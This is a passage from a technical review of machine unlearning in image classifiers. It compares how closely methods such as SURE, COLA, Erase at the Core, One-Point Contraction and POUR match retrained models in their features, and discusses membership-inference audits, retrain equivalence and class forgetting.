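| CKA, forget images | 0.777–0.836 | 0.09 |
| CKA, retain images | 0.914–0.936 | 0.10 |
| Shift direction, forget images | 0.934–0.960 | 17.96 |
| Shift direction, retain images | 0.439–0.654 | 1.97 |
| CKA along the shift | 0.654–0.793 | 0.03 |
| CKA perpendicular to the shift | 0.767–0.835 | 0.08 |

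The held-out model passed on five diagnostics and was inconclusive on one. Six of the seven unlearning methods were detected on all six diagnostics. The seventh, POUR-P, which works directly on the features, was detected on four and inconclusive on the two that use retain images.

On forget images, the held-out model had an average CKA score of 0.800 with the ten references, and the original model had 0.580. SSD scored 0.603, closing only about a tenth of that gap. SCRUB scored 0.517, so it was further from the retrained models than the original model was.

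Some of the mismatch that the audit detects is in the features of retain images, which the network was not asked to forget. On these images, SCRUB moved the average feature vector about 4.6 times as far as retraining did, and in a partly opposite direction (a cosine of −0.28). This shift is a side effect of unlearning, not residual information. Of SCRUB and SSD, only SSD also fails the probe test.

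Yong and colleagues treat a model outside the interval as inconsistent with retraining on that diagnostic. If a model falls inside the interval, they conclude only that it has shown no signature, not that it has forgotten the data or that privacy is guaranteed. This caution is right, since ten models are a small sample.

Training the ten reference models took 3,519 seconds, just under one hour, on an A100 graphics processor. That experiment uses the same ten models for every method and diagnostic, but a different forget set requires ten new ones. On ImageNet, Jeon and colleagues took 44 hours to retrain one model, so retraining ten would take more than 18 days on the same machine.

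### Removing examples or removing a concept

The retrained model's high probe scores have led researchers to opposite conclusions about the goal of unlearning. Jeon and colleagues treat retraining as the target and count anything beyond it as "over-unlearning". Gao and colleagues consider a probe score below the retrained model's an improvement, because the retrained model still contains transferable features that identify the class. Jang and colleagues go further and recommend resetting layers to remove what the model learned in pretraining.

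Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that the field uses one word for two problems. Their term for the older one is untraining. Let D be the training data, S the forget set and A(D) the weights that training on D produces, which vary with the random seed. Let U be the weights after unlearning. The usual formal definition requires, for every set R of possible weights,

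Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U ∈ R] + δ,

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε and δ are both zero, nobody can tell the two procedures apart, however many times they run them. The features and the outputs on any fixed images depend only on the weights, so by the data processing inequality they obey the same bound. Matching retraining in this sense therefore includes matching its features, up to the normal variation between runs.

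Untraining removes only the knowledge that depends on the examples in S. Triantafillou and colleagues define unlearning as treating S as a sample of some concept or behaviour and aiming for a model that never trained on any instance of it. The target is then A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every example of the concept in D. Their example is a dataset of shapes with a forget set of two circles and a star. After untraining, the model still classifies the two circles correctly, because it can learn about circles from those left in the dataset, but it gets the star wrong. After unlearning, it gets every circle and star wrong.

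They assign privacy requests to untraining and the removal of dangerous capabilities to unlearning. This is sensible, since a person who withdraws a photograph has no claim on what the network learned from other people's photographs, while someone who wants a model to know nothing about making weapons needs that knowledge removed regardless of which documents it came from.

The distinction does not settle the dispute over class forgetting, because the two targets are the same model when the forget set contains every example of the concept, as Triantafillou and colleagues point out. This happens when all the aeroplanes are removed from the training data of a network trained from scratch, so a probe score of 77% on the retrained model is a correct result under either definition. Asking for a lower score sets a third goal, that the features should be useless for recognising aeroplanes, whatever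 they were learned from.

The distinction does help with the pretrained transformers. Jang and colleagues' retrained model has perfectly untrained the petrol pumps if D is only the fine-tuning data. But if D includes the pretraining data, S_full also contains all the petrol pumps in ImageNet-21K, and the model is far from having unlearned them.

The third goal is defensible where the content itself is dangerous, but it has drawbacks that matching retraining doesn't. Features that help to identify aeroplanes also help with birds and ships, so removing them may harm the retained classes. If the network represents a class worse than it would represent any unfamiliar object, that class may also stand out, much as an unusually high loss does. The retrained model can also no longer serve as the baseline. A probe can learn a good deal from almost any set of features, so a claim of erasure needs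 another baseline, such as the same probe on an untrained network.

### When retraining may be out of reach

In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) object to the retrained model for a different reason. They argue that a large class of methods cannot reliably match even its predictions. They call an unlearning method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent is the standard example. They define retrain equivalence as a mean squared difference of at most some small number ε between the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on a test set.

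The argument concerns models trained in stages, such as a language model that learns from general text, then instructions, then safety examples. Two models can go through the same stages in different orders and end up with different weights. A local method receives the same forget set in both cases and no information about the order.

A model with a single weight θ shows the mechanism. Suppose the forget set is one example with input 1 and target y. Gradient ascent on the squared error (θ − y)² with step size η changes θ to θ + 2η(θ − y). If two models with different weights both take this step, the gap between their weights grows by a factor of 1 + 2η. With η = 0.05, a gap of 0.1 grows by 10% a step and reaches 11.7 after 50 steps.

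Yu and colleagues prove the general version for linear regression with more weights than examples. Training has two stages, each with a penalty for moving away from the previous stage's weights. If Δ₀ is the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning, then after t steps it is

Δₜ = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) XᵀX,

where X is the matrix of the k forget inputs. The part of the difference that lies in the directions of those inputs grows exponentially, and the rest stays as it was. They show that the growing part is not zero at the start and that it affects predictions on a large enough test set. Now suppose both models were within ε of the same retrained model. Then they would be within 4ε of each other. Once their predictions are further apart than that, at least one of them has failed.

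The theorem supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. It applies only after enough steps of gradient ascent. Because squared error has no upper limit, running gradient ascent for long enough will usually move even a single model far from any fixed target, regardless of its training order. In practice people stop early, and the theorem does not rule out stopping each model at its own best step.

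The experiments show that the order of the training data affects unlearning even within one epoch. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on the same four datasets, placing a safety dataset first, second, third or last. They then unlearned the safety dataset with gradient ascent and two gentler variants. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of the trained refusals by 14.9 when the safety data had come first and by 2.9 when they had come last. Forgetting was slowest when the safety data had come last in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. These results support the claim that no single recipe suits every training history. They don't show how far each unlearned model is from a retrained one, because the experiments only compare the orders with one another.

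Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use the retain set, that change the original training to prepare for unlearning, or that come with formal certificates and stronger assumptions about access. Their theorem therefore does not cover NegGrad+, SCRUB or the usual form of SalUn, which all use retained images. It also does not cover a ResNet-18 trained from scratch in a single stage, the setting for most of the evidence on features. Where the theorem applies, it also limits feature matching, because two models whose predictions differ cannot have both the same features and the same head.

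Yu and colleagues conclude that the field should rethink its definition of unlearning where training histories are hard to obtain. This is a good reason not to promise retrain equivalence for a language model trained in many stages, but a weaker reason to stop using retrained models as a reference on small benchmarks. Yong and colleagues can train ten such models in an hour on these benchmarks, and the reference only has to show how close a method comes to retraining.

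## Detecting individual forgotten samples from features, and training against detection

When the forget set consists of individual photographs, probing for their class is a weak test of unlearning, because the retain set still contains that class and a retrained model recognises it too. A better test is whether the features of a forgotten dog photograph differ from those of a dog photograph the network has never seen. In a retrained model they can differ only by chance, since both photographs are new to it.

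### Membership tests on features

Sepahvand and colleagues turned the two common output tests into attacks on features. Both attacks use a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by a vote among the recorded images whose features are closest to its own.

- In the forget-versus-test attack, the attacker records the features of some forget images and some test images, then checks how well the vote separates the two groups.
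- In the training-versus-test attack, the attacker records the features of training and test images and lets the vote label each forget image as one or the other. This version needs no known examples of forgotten images.

These attacks use all 512 features of each image, while the loss-based versions use a single number. Sepahvand and colleagues preferred nearest neighbours to logistic regression, the usual choice for outputs, because feature space has many dimensions and the forget set may be very small. As with the probe, the score means little without the same attack's score on a retrained model for comparison.

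A nearest-neighbour attack can miss a signal that a linear test would find. Suppose each of the 512 features varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and unlearning has shifted all forgotten images by 3 along one of them. A threshold on that feature would classify 93% of images correctly. But the squared distance between two images averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 64, and the shift adds an average of only 9 when just one of the two was forgotten, so the neighbours hardly change. A failed nearest-neighbour attack is therefore weak evidence that the features don't reveal which images were forgotten.

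Some systems output the features themselves. A face recognition system, for example, compares two photographs by the similarity of their feature vectors. *Damnatio Memoriae* (2026) measured how far the similarity scores for two photographs of the same forgotten person were from the scores for unrelated people. Unlearning with NegGrad+ should have reduced this distance, but on the training photographs the distance rose from 0.480 to 0.968, which means the forgotten people had become more distinctive.

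### The argument that the loss is enough

*White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) proved that, under certain assumptions, the best possible membership test needs only the model's loss on the image being tested. Weights and features would then add nothing, which is a theoretical objection to all attacks on features.

They assume that each sample zᵢ enters the training set independently with probability λ, and that training produces weights θ with probability proportional to

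exp(−(1/T) Σ mᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)),

where ℓ is the loss, mᵢ is 1 for samples in the training set and 0 for the others, and T is a temperature that sets how random training is. Two sets of weights with the same total training loss are equally likely. The proof then takes four steps:

1. Let p(θ) be the distribution of weights when a sample z is not in the training set, with the other samples fixed.
2. Adding z to the training set changes the distribution to p(θ) exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T)/C, where C is the average of exp(−ℓ(t, z)/T) over weights t drawn from p.
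3. Divide the second distribution by the first. The factor p(θ) cancels, and only the loss on z and the constant C remain.
4. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that z was in the training set are (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z))/T + log(λ/(1 − λ)), where τ(z) = −T log C.

The threshold τ(z) is a typical loss on z for models that never trained on it. If T is 1, λ is one half, the typical loss is 2 and the model's loss is 0.5, the log-odds of membership are 1.5, which is a probability of 82%. An attacker who does not know the other samples averages this probability over what they could be.

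The threshold differs from image to image because some images are harder than others. Sablayrolles and colleagues point out that a test with one threshold for every image only roughly approximates the best test. A feature attack can therefore beat a simple loss test without contradicting the theorem.

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumed distribution of the weights because stochastic gradient descent takes finite steps and its learning rate does not shrink to zero, as that distribution would require. They derive the best test for such training near a minimum where the loss is roughly quadratic, assuming that leaving out one sample barely changes the minimum's loss or curvature. Its score contains the loss and several other terms, two of which matter in practice and can be computed only with access to the weights.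 One is the size of H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ, z), where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. This estimates how far the sample z on its own would move the weights θ. The other is how well that movement lines up with the one the remaining training data would cause.

The Inverse Hessian Attack uses this score. The table compares the attack with LiRA by the probability that each ranks a random member above a random non-member; guessing would give 0.5.

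| Dataset | LiRA | Inverse Hessian Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 0.644 | 0.703 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 0.578 | 0.594 |
| MNIST-Odd (odd or even digits) | 0.568 | 0.542 |

The attack needs to know every other training record, which gives it an unfair advantage over LiRA, so Suri and colleagues gave a loss-based attack the same knowledge on a smaller version of Purchase-100. The loss-based attack scored 0.737, and theirs scored 0.791. Access to the weights therefore seems to help, at least in the very small networks they tested. But their attack does much worse without knowledge of the other records, and it uses gradients and curvature instead of features. It involves features only indirectly, through the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights, (p(x) − t)h(x)ᵀ, where h(x) is the feature vector.

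Papers still disagree on this. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) cites the loss-only result as a reason to study attacks on outputs alone, while *LeakBoost* (2026) describes activations and gradients as richer sources of evidence.

### Why unlearning breaks the assumptions

The theorem compares a model trained on z with one never trained on z. A forgotten sample fits neither case, because the model was trained on it and unlearning then changed the weights. Bayes' rule still applies, but the ratio now compares weights after z was unlearned with weights that never depended on z, and there is no reason to expect everything except the loss to cancel.

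Suppose the original model satisfied the assumption exactly. A gradient ascent step changes its weights to θ + η∇ℓ(θ, z), which moves them in a direction specific to z. If the operator stops when the loss on z reaches its typical value, the loss test can no longer detect z, but the weights have still moved along z's gradient. Output-only objectives make this more likely because they act on the loss, the quantity that the test measures. The two-coordinate example is the extreme case, with equal losses and perfectly separable features. The loss-only theorem is therefore a fair objection to feature attacks on ordinary models but a poor one to feature attacks on unlearned models.

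Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) support this with experiments in *Reminiscence Attack on Residuals*. They removed a random tenth of the training images and ran LiRA on the unlearned models. They then trained each model a little further on retained images only, at a tenth of the original learning rate, and ran LiRA again. CIFAR-20 is CIFAR-100 with its labels merged into 20 broad classes. Random guessing would score 50%.

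| Model | CIFAR-10, before and after (%) | CIFAR-20, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 50.6, 50.3 | 51.2, 51.4 |
| Random labels | 51.5, 52.2 | 53.2, 57.1 |
| SCRUB | 50.9, 51.6 | 57.6, 63.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 51.5, 55.6 | 61.8, 72.9 |

The extra training used no forgotten images, yet it exposed more of them in the unlearned models and none in the retrained one. The unlearned models' weights must have held information that LiRA could not at first get from the outputs. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to "pseudo-convergence", in which a model's accuracy on forgotten images resembles a retrained model's only because the model has not converged on the retained data. Once it converges, it again classifies forgotten images more accurately than unseen ones. Even before the extra training, however, an ordinary output test would have distinguished the gradient ascent model on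 CIFAR-20 from the retrained model, since their retain accuracies were 80.7% and 100%.

An attacker who kept a copy of the original model can also compare its predictions on an image with those of the unlearned model. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies such attacks with full retraining as the unlearning method. Even then, the change in predictions can reveal which images were in the training data. Matching a retrained model more closely, in outputs or in features, therefore cannot prevent this leak.

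### Training the features to defeat a detector

Sepahvand and colleagues' own method, SURE, builds a membership test into the unlearning and trains the features so that the test fails. It adapts domain-adversarial training, a technique for learning features that do not reveal which of two collections an image came from. Here the collections are the forget set and a validation set of the same size and distribution. The original model never trained on the validation images, and they need no labels.

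The network has three parts. The feature extractor h and the head g start from the original model's weights. A new domain classifier D, a small two-layer network with random starting weights, takes an image's features and estimates the probability that the image belongs to the forget set. With n forget images, the two parts of the loss are

L_class = mean cross-entropy on the retain set,

L_domain = (1/n) × [sum of −log D(h(x)) over forget images + sum of −log(1 − D(h(x))) over validation images].

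The two losses combine into E = L_class − λ L_domain, where λ now sets the weight of L_domain. The feature extractor and head are trained to minimise E, while the domain classifier D is trained to maximise it by minimising L_domain. The goal of training is a saddle point, where neither side can do better by changing only its own parameters. In the ideal case, forget and validation features have the same distribution at that point, so D can do no better than output one half for every image, and L_domain is 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

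One training step, with learning rate μ, runs in this order:

1. Pass retain images through h and g and compute L_class.
2. Pass forget and validation images through h and D and compute L_domain.
3. Update the head by −μ∇L_class and the domain classifier by −μλ∇L_domain, so that each gets better at its own task.
4. Send the gradient of L_domain back towards h through a gradient reversal layer. This layer leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −1 on the way back.
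5. Update the feature extractor by −μ(∇L_class − λ∇L_domain). It becomes better at classifying retain images and worse at giving away forget images.

If D gives a forget image a probability of 0.8, D's update pushes that probability towards 1, while the feature extractor's update changes the image's features to lower it. Lowering it to 0.1 would not hide the image for long, because D would learn to associate low values with forgetting.

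### Unseen images as a substitute for the retrained model

SURE works without a retrained model to copy. A retrained model would have seen neither the forget images nor the validation images, so if both sets come from the same distribution, their features in that model would also share a distribution. SURE enforces this match in the unlearned model, where the validation features are readily available.

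The property is necessary but not sufficient for matching a retrained model. L_domain compares two groups of images within one model, so the features of both groups could move together away from their positions in a retrained model without L_domain detecting the change.

The gap is widest in class forgetting. If the forget set contains every training image of an aeroplane, a validation set from the same distribution contains unseen aeroplanes. In the original model, both groups lie in or near the aeroplane cluster. Making them indistinguishable removes the signs that particular aeroplanes were in the training data, but it doesn't require the cluster to change, so a probe may still identify aeroplanes easily. This is the right outcome when someone has withdrawn a few photographs, but not when the model must forget the whole class.

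Very small forget sets cause a different problem. Ten forget and ten validation images are only 20 points in 512 dimensions, and a flat boundary can almost always separate so few points however they are labelled. The domain classifier can therefore succeed by memorising them. If it does, training pushes the feature extractor to hide accidental differences between the two sets.

### How SURE performed

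Sepahvand and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without the random crops and flips that usually limit memorisation. They removed 1,000 random images, part of a class or a whole class, and repeated each experiment with five forget sets. The table covers the removal of part of a class and gives the gap from the retrained model in percentage points. Each cell gives the figure for the best epoch, then the average over the five best epochs.

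| Accuracy on | SURE | ℓ1-sparse | SCRUB | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain set | 0.46, 0.42 | 0.03, 2.15 | 1.50, 1.33 | 7.82, 6.37 |
| Forget set | 1.00, 2.52 | 3.00, 3.00 | 2.00, 3.88 | 4.20, 14.64 |
| Test set | 0.34, 0.66 | 0.62, 1.48 | 1.26, 1.02 | 0.40, 0.88 |
| Test images of the affected class | 0.84, 2.41 | 2.04, 2.53 | 1.68, 2.24 | 2.34, 3.34 |

SURE has the smallest gap in six of the eight comparisons, although several of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Its results also depend less on the size of the forget set. When the researchers tuned every method to forget 500 images and then used the same settings to forget 100 and 10, SURE's lead over ℓ1-sparse and SCRUB grew.

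All of these measure outputs. The direct evidence about features comes from the two nearest-neighbour attacks, which Sepahvand and colleagues report for 10 forgotten images from one class. SURE's score was the closest to the retrained model's on both attacks. Because there are only 10 images, each one accounts for ten points of the training-versus-test attack's result in one run, or two points of the average over five runs, so the ranking is less certain than the accuracy figures.

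ℓ1-sparse complicates the case for working on features. It has no feature term at all, yet it usually came second, and the weights of its penultimate layer were the closest to the retrained model's. Its penalty on large weights may bring them closer to almost any reference simply by shrinking them. On a small vision transformer, SURE came closer to retraining on four measures and ℓ1-sparse on three when the forget set was ten images of a class. The two also tied on a repair task, in which the researchers swapped the labels of some images between two classes and then unlearned those images. Both models still misclassified 12.25% of them, while the incompetent teacher misclassified 8.75%.

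### Canaries and random forgetting

For a harder test, Sepahvand and colleagues replaced 50 of 1,000 forget images with scrambled ones before training the original model. Such planted examples are called canaries. They have nothing in common with the other data, so a network can only learn their labels by memorising them. SURE had smaller accuracy gaps than every other method tested, on both the canaries and the ordinary images.

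This shows that the model stopped giving the memorised answers, but not whether its features still reveal that it was trained on the canaries. A feature attack on those 50 images could test that. SURE's substitute for retraining is also poorly suited to canaries. A retrained model's features would clearly separate scrambled images from ordinary photographs, so hiding that difference moves the features away from the retrained model's unless the validation set also contains scrambled images.

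When the forget set was a random sample from all classes, the loss-based membership tests were largely ineffective, giving similar results for the retrained model and all the unlearning methods. The retrained model has seen neither the forget images nor the test images, so an attack that tries to tell them apart should do no better than chance, but poor unlearning methods also pass this test. Xiao and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10, where two output attacks scored between 50% and 54% on every unlearned model. Such a result is informative only if the same attack succeeds on the original model, and even then it may miss information that remains in the features.

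Random forgetting is also the setting where SURE needs the most computation. It needs more updates than the other methods, and each update also trains the domain classifier, so ℓ1-sparse is faster. Sepahvand and colleagues suggest a separate domain classifier for each class, which would, for example, compare forgotten dogs only with unseen dogs. This should make each comparison easier but would require training and storing several classifiers.

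### Moving features towards an average

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning on Pre-trained Models by Residual Feature Alignment Using LoRA*, give the forgotten images a fixed destination instead. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes a layer's weights W and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A. The layer's output for an input x becomes

Wx + BAx,

the old features plus a correction. B starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly like the original. Training then adjusts the corrections at every chosen layer:

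- For retain images, it pushes BAx towards zero, which preserves the old features.
- For forget images, it pushes BAx towards m − Wx, where m is the average feature vector of the retain images at that layer. The sum then approaches m.

Another loss trains the head on the true labels of retain images and pulls the predictions on forget images towards the average prediction on the retain set. Afterwards, BA can be added into W, so the final network is no larger or slower than the original.

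On a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, the method unlearned random samples in 92 seconds, while retraining took 1,222 seconds. A membership attack then classified 89% of the forgotten images as training images, compared with 86% for the retrained model, 99% after SCRUB and 6% after unlearning with an incompetent teacher. The attack used only the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, so it did not test the features the method had changed.

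A feature attack might well succeed, because the training target is wrong for sample forgetting. Training moves every forgotten image toward the average of all ten classes, whereas a retrained model places an unseen dog near other dogs. If the training reached its target, all the forgotten images would sit at the same point, and a nearest-neighbour vote would easily identify them. The good results depend on stopping early. After one epoch, forget accuracy was 97.7%, close to the retrained model's 96.9%, but after two it had fallen to 90.6%.

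Qin and colleagues measure distances between features, mostly from the original model. On random forget images, their unlearned model's features were 1.27 from the original's and the retrained model's were 1.21, which they count as a success. But two models can be equally far from the original in different directions. In a comparison on class forgetting, they also report distances from the retrained model. On forget images, the original was 2.52 away and the unlearned model 2.40. On retain images, both were 2.32 away. The method changed the features without bringing them much closer to the retrained model's.

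### Slightly altered forgotten images

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, look for traces in the neighbourhood of each forgotten image. Their "residual knowledge" measures outputs, not features. For a forget image x with label y, they add small random changes to obtain variants x′ and compute

r = (share of variants the unlearned model classifies as y) / (share the retrained model classifies as y).

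If the unlearned model correctly classifies 90 of 100 slightly altered copies of a forget image and the retrained model correctly classifies 60, the ratio r is 1.5. A value above 1 suggests that the unlearned model still retains information about images close to the one it was meant to forget. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of forget images showed this residual knowledge under changes of size 0.03, which are too small to notice.

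The measure requires the two models to agree on slightly altered versions of the forget images as well as on the originals. It can therefore detect a model that matches the retrained one on the originals but not on the altered versions. It still does not detect a difference in features that leaves the head's output unchanged on both sets.

In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, which removed half of one class, fine-tuning on the retain set and CF-k left the ratio well above 1. Gradient ascent and SSD pushed it below 1 even on unaltered images, a sign that they had forgotten too much. Hsu and colleagues then trained directly against the problem with RURK, which lowers the loss on retain images and raises it on altered forget images that the model still classifies correctly. The objective uses only outputs and is much like NegGrad+ applied to altered copies. The two methods did about equally well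 on the standard tests, with average gaps from retraining of 2.65 points for RURK and 2.71 for NegGrad+. RURK suppressed recognition more strongly than NegGrad+ mainly under larger changes to the images.

The ratio lacks a check against ordinary variation between retrained models. Hsu and colleagues set the retrained model's value to exactly 1, which amounts to comparing the model with itself. If one retrained model classifies 50 of 100 variants correctly and another, trained with a different seed, classifies all 100 correctly, the ratio is 0.5 in one direction and 2 in the other. The average is 1.25, although neither model was trained on the image. An average slightly above 1 is therefore expected even with perfect unlearning.

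The same problem weakens their claim that disagreement on altered images is inevitable. Their proof assumes that the two models agree on at most half of all possible inputs. Its lower bound on the chance of disagreement also falls to zero when δ is zero in the formal definition of unlearning. Two models retrained with different seeds meet that definition perfectly and can still disagree, so disagreement near a forgotten image is evidence of a trace only when it exceeds the disagreement between separate retraining runs.

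## Methods that remove a forgotten class from the features

SURE makes the features of a few withdrawn photographs blend in with those of unseen photographs of the same class, so it can leave the class where it was. Forgetting a whole class requires moving the class's features. Some methods push them into the clusters of the retained classes. Others shrink them to a point, project out the direction that set them apart, or compress them with an added layer. Gao and colleagues instead change the head so that training cannot easily lower a class's score without moving its features. The results depend heavily on where the features end up, because a class whose features still form a separate cluster is recognisable even if that cluster has moved.

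### Merging the class into its neighbours

Jeon and colleagues built COLA, short for "collapse and align", to accompany their information index. It uses only the retain set and has two phases:

1. In the collapse phase, train the feature extractor with a supervised contrastive loss. For an image i and another image p of the same class, the loss is −log [exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ)], where z stands for an image's features, a runs over all the other images in the batch, and τ is a temperature. The loss falls as images of one class draw together and different classes move apart.
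2. In the align phase, give the head new random weights and train the whole network on the retain set with cross-entropy.

Neither phase uses the forgotten images. As the retained classes tighten, no term in the loss keeps the forgotten images clustered, and Jeon and colleagues expect them to fall into the retained clusters. The researchers avoided scattering the forgotten features directly because that could damage the model.

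COLA did very well in Jeon and colleagues' own experiments. With one CIFAR-10 class removed from a ResNet-18, its index was 0.010, where 0 matches retraining, and its test accuracy was 95.4%, against 95.6% for the retrained model. COLA took five minutes, while retraining took two and a half hours. With five ImageNet classes removed from a ResNet-50, the index was 0.040, with a standard deviation of 0.042, and COLA took under three hours, against 44 for retraining. The index covers only the last two blocks of the ResNet-18 and the last three of the ResNet-50. Jeon and colleagues left out the earlier layers because the original and retrained models hold similar amounts of information there.

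The result did not carry over to a larger forget set. When Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) removed 100 random ImageNet classes from a ResNet-50 in *Erase at the Core*, COLA's index was 0.867, close to that of the original model. The number of classes cannot fully explain this, because COLA had the lowest index of all the methods when Jeon and colleagues removed 20 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes, but scored 0.744 when Lee and colleagues removed ten. Training may matter more, because COLA needs enough of it for the features of the forgotten images to drift. Lee and colleagues ran COLA on ImageNet for only three epochs with a small learning rate, and its features kept a CKA of 0.89 with the original's.

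### Pulling on several layers at once

Lee and colleagues' own method, Erase at the Core, pulls the forgotten images towards the retained ones at four depths of the network. A ResNet-50 has four stages, and after each of the first three they attach a small module of convolutional blocks with its own classifier. At the fourth stage they use the network's own features and head. The loss at each depth is

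1.5 × (contrastive term) + 1.5 × (cross-entropy on the retain set),

and the four losses count with weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, because deeper layers hold more information about classes. The method needs both the forget set and the retain set. After unlearning, the modules come off and the network has its old shape.

The contrastive term first scales all the feature vectors to length 1. It is then

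−(1/τ) × (average of z_f·z_r over all pairs of a forgotten image f and a retained image r).

That average equals the inner product of the mean forgotten vector and the mean retained vector. For fixed retained features, the term is therefore lowest when every forgotten image's vector points in the same direction as the retained mean. If two retained clusters lie at 0° and 60°, the term is lowest when a forgotten image lies at 30°, between the clusters and inside neither. Taken alone, the term favours placing all forgotten images at one point over spreading them across the retained classes. Training doesn't seem to reach this extreme, since Lee and colleagues' t-SNE plot shows a forgotten class dispersed among its neighbours.

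The table gives their results for 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. "Contrastive unlearning" is an earlier method that applies the contrastive idea at a single layer.

| Model | Forget accuracy, test images (%) | Retain accuracy, test images (%) | CKA with original, forget images | Index without its sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.1 | 76.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.6 | 0.86 | 0 |
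| COLA | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.89 | 0.867 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 0.0 | 75.5 | 0.70 | 0.403 |
| Erase at the Core | 0.0 | 73.8 | 0.39 | 0.051 |

Erase at the Core is closest to the retrained model on the index but furthest from it on CKA. Lee and colleagues treat the low CKA as a success. They rank methods by the harmonic mean of nine scores, one of which is 100 minus the CKA with the original model in per cent. Erase at the Core scores 85.8. This ranking cannot measure closeness to retraining, because the retrained model itself would score 57.3, below the 59.6 of SalUn, whose test accuracy on the retained classes had dropped to 36%.

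Reporting the index without its sign hides another kind of overshoot, because a value of 0.051 could mean that slightly too much information remains or slightly too little. When Lee and colleagues tested the method without its added modules, the index was −0.233, which they call over-forgetting.

Erase at the Core did less well on Kim and colleagues' harder test, which removes the 100 ImageNet classes closest to a set of bird photographs and then classifies the photographs by a nearest-neighbour vote. Accuracy was 43.0% with the original model's features, 22.8% with the retrained model's and 45.5% after Erase at the Core, so the features still separated bird species as well as before. CKA did not reveal this, because the similarity to the original was 0.78, almost the same as the retrained model's 0.79. COLA did much better, lowering accuracy to 28.9%, despite an index of 0.802.

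The index tests whether forgotten images stand out from retained ones, while the vote tests whether the features distinguish one bird from another. A nearest-neighbour vote depends only on which images are closest, so it can still detect small differences between birds even if they have all moved together.

The evidence that depth itself helps is also limited. Lee and colleagues computed both feature measures in the last stage only, so their results reveal little about the first three. Adding the multi-layer scheme to COLA lowered its index only from 0.867 to 0.846. For DUCK, which moves forgotten images towards the centres of wrong classes, the index fell from 0.538 to 0.511. Lee and colleagues also had to train the modules first, for 80 epochs on the full dataset with the main network frozen, compared with 182 epochs to train the original network.

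### Shrinking the class to a point

One-Point Contraction, from Jung and colleagues, aims for a single point openly. Its basic loss is

(mean cross-entropy on the retain set) + (mean length of the score vector f(x) on the forget set),

so training pushes all ten class scores of a forgotten image towards zero. Jung and colleagues give two reasons. A small region around one point has little room to represent differences between images. And networks tend to give unfamiliar images shorter feature vectors and less confident predictions, which they also observed for the forgotten classes in a retrained model.

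They prove that short score vectors force uncertain predictions. Let C be the number of classes and r the length of the score vector:

1. Adding the same number to every score changes nothing, so the most confident prediction for a given length has scores that add up to zero.
2. Among those, the entropy is lowest when one score is high and all the others are equal.
3. The gap between the high score and the others is then v = r√(C/(C − 1)).
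4. The top class gets a probability of eᵛ/(eᵛ + C − 1), and no score vector of length r can produce a lower entropy than this one.

With ten classes and a score vector of length 1, the top probability is at most 24% and the entropy is at least 2.22, close to the maximum of 2.30. At length 5, the network can be 96% confident. The converse of the theorem is false, since ten equal scores of 100 give maximum entropy even though the vector is long.

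The loss acts on the scores, although the goal concerns the features. Jung and colleagues argue that either would do, because the head can stretch a feature vector only by a limited factor. That limit guarantees that short feature vectors give short score vectors. But short score vectors can also come from long feature vectors, because a feature vector can have any length in the directions that the head maps to zero. Jung and colleagues themselves show that the scores can be changed without changing the features. They froze the feature extractor and solved directly for a head that outputs zeros on forgotten images. Its accuracy on test images was 0.4% for the three forgotten CIFAR-10 classes and 95.3% for the others.

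The evidence that full training also changes the features is therefore experimental. The features' CKA with the original model's features was far below the retrained model's, and a linear map back to the original features recovered only 45.0% accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, about 25 points less than for the retrained model. One possible reason is that the loss uses the vector's length rather than its square. The loss's gradient with respect to the scores stays the same size as the vector shrinks, so the push on the features does not fade as it does with random labels.

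The method also kept 93.1% test accuracy on the retained classes, slightly more than the retrained model's 91.7%. The CIFAR-10 run took 1,019 seconds, which is slower than SalUn (288 seconds) but faster than retraining (3,547 seconds).

### Projecting out the class's direction

Le and colleagues' POUR removes a forgotten class from the features by projection. It relies on the symmetric arrangement of class means that neural collapse produces. Projecting out the forgotten class's direction from a perfectly symmetric arrangement leaves the remaining means in a perfectly symmetric arrangement with one class fewer. POUR-P applies this projection in closed form, and POUR-D trains the feature extractor towards the result by distillation.

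Three classes are enough to check the claim by hand. Subtract the overall mean and place the class means at

μ_A = (1, 0), μ_B = (−0.5, 0.87), μ_C = (−0.5, −0.87),

which are 120° apart. To forget A, remove the direction of μ_A by setting the first coordinate to zero. The means become

A: (0, 0), B: (0, 0.87), C: (0, −0.87).

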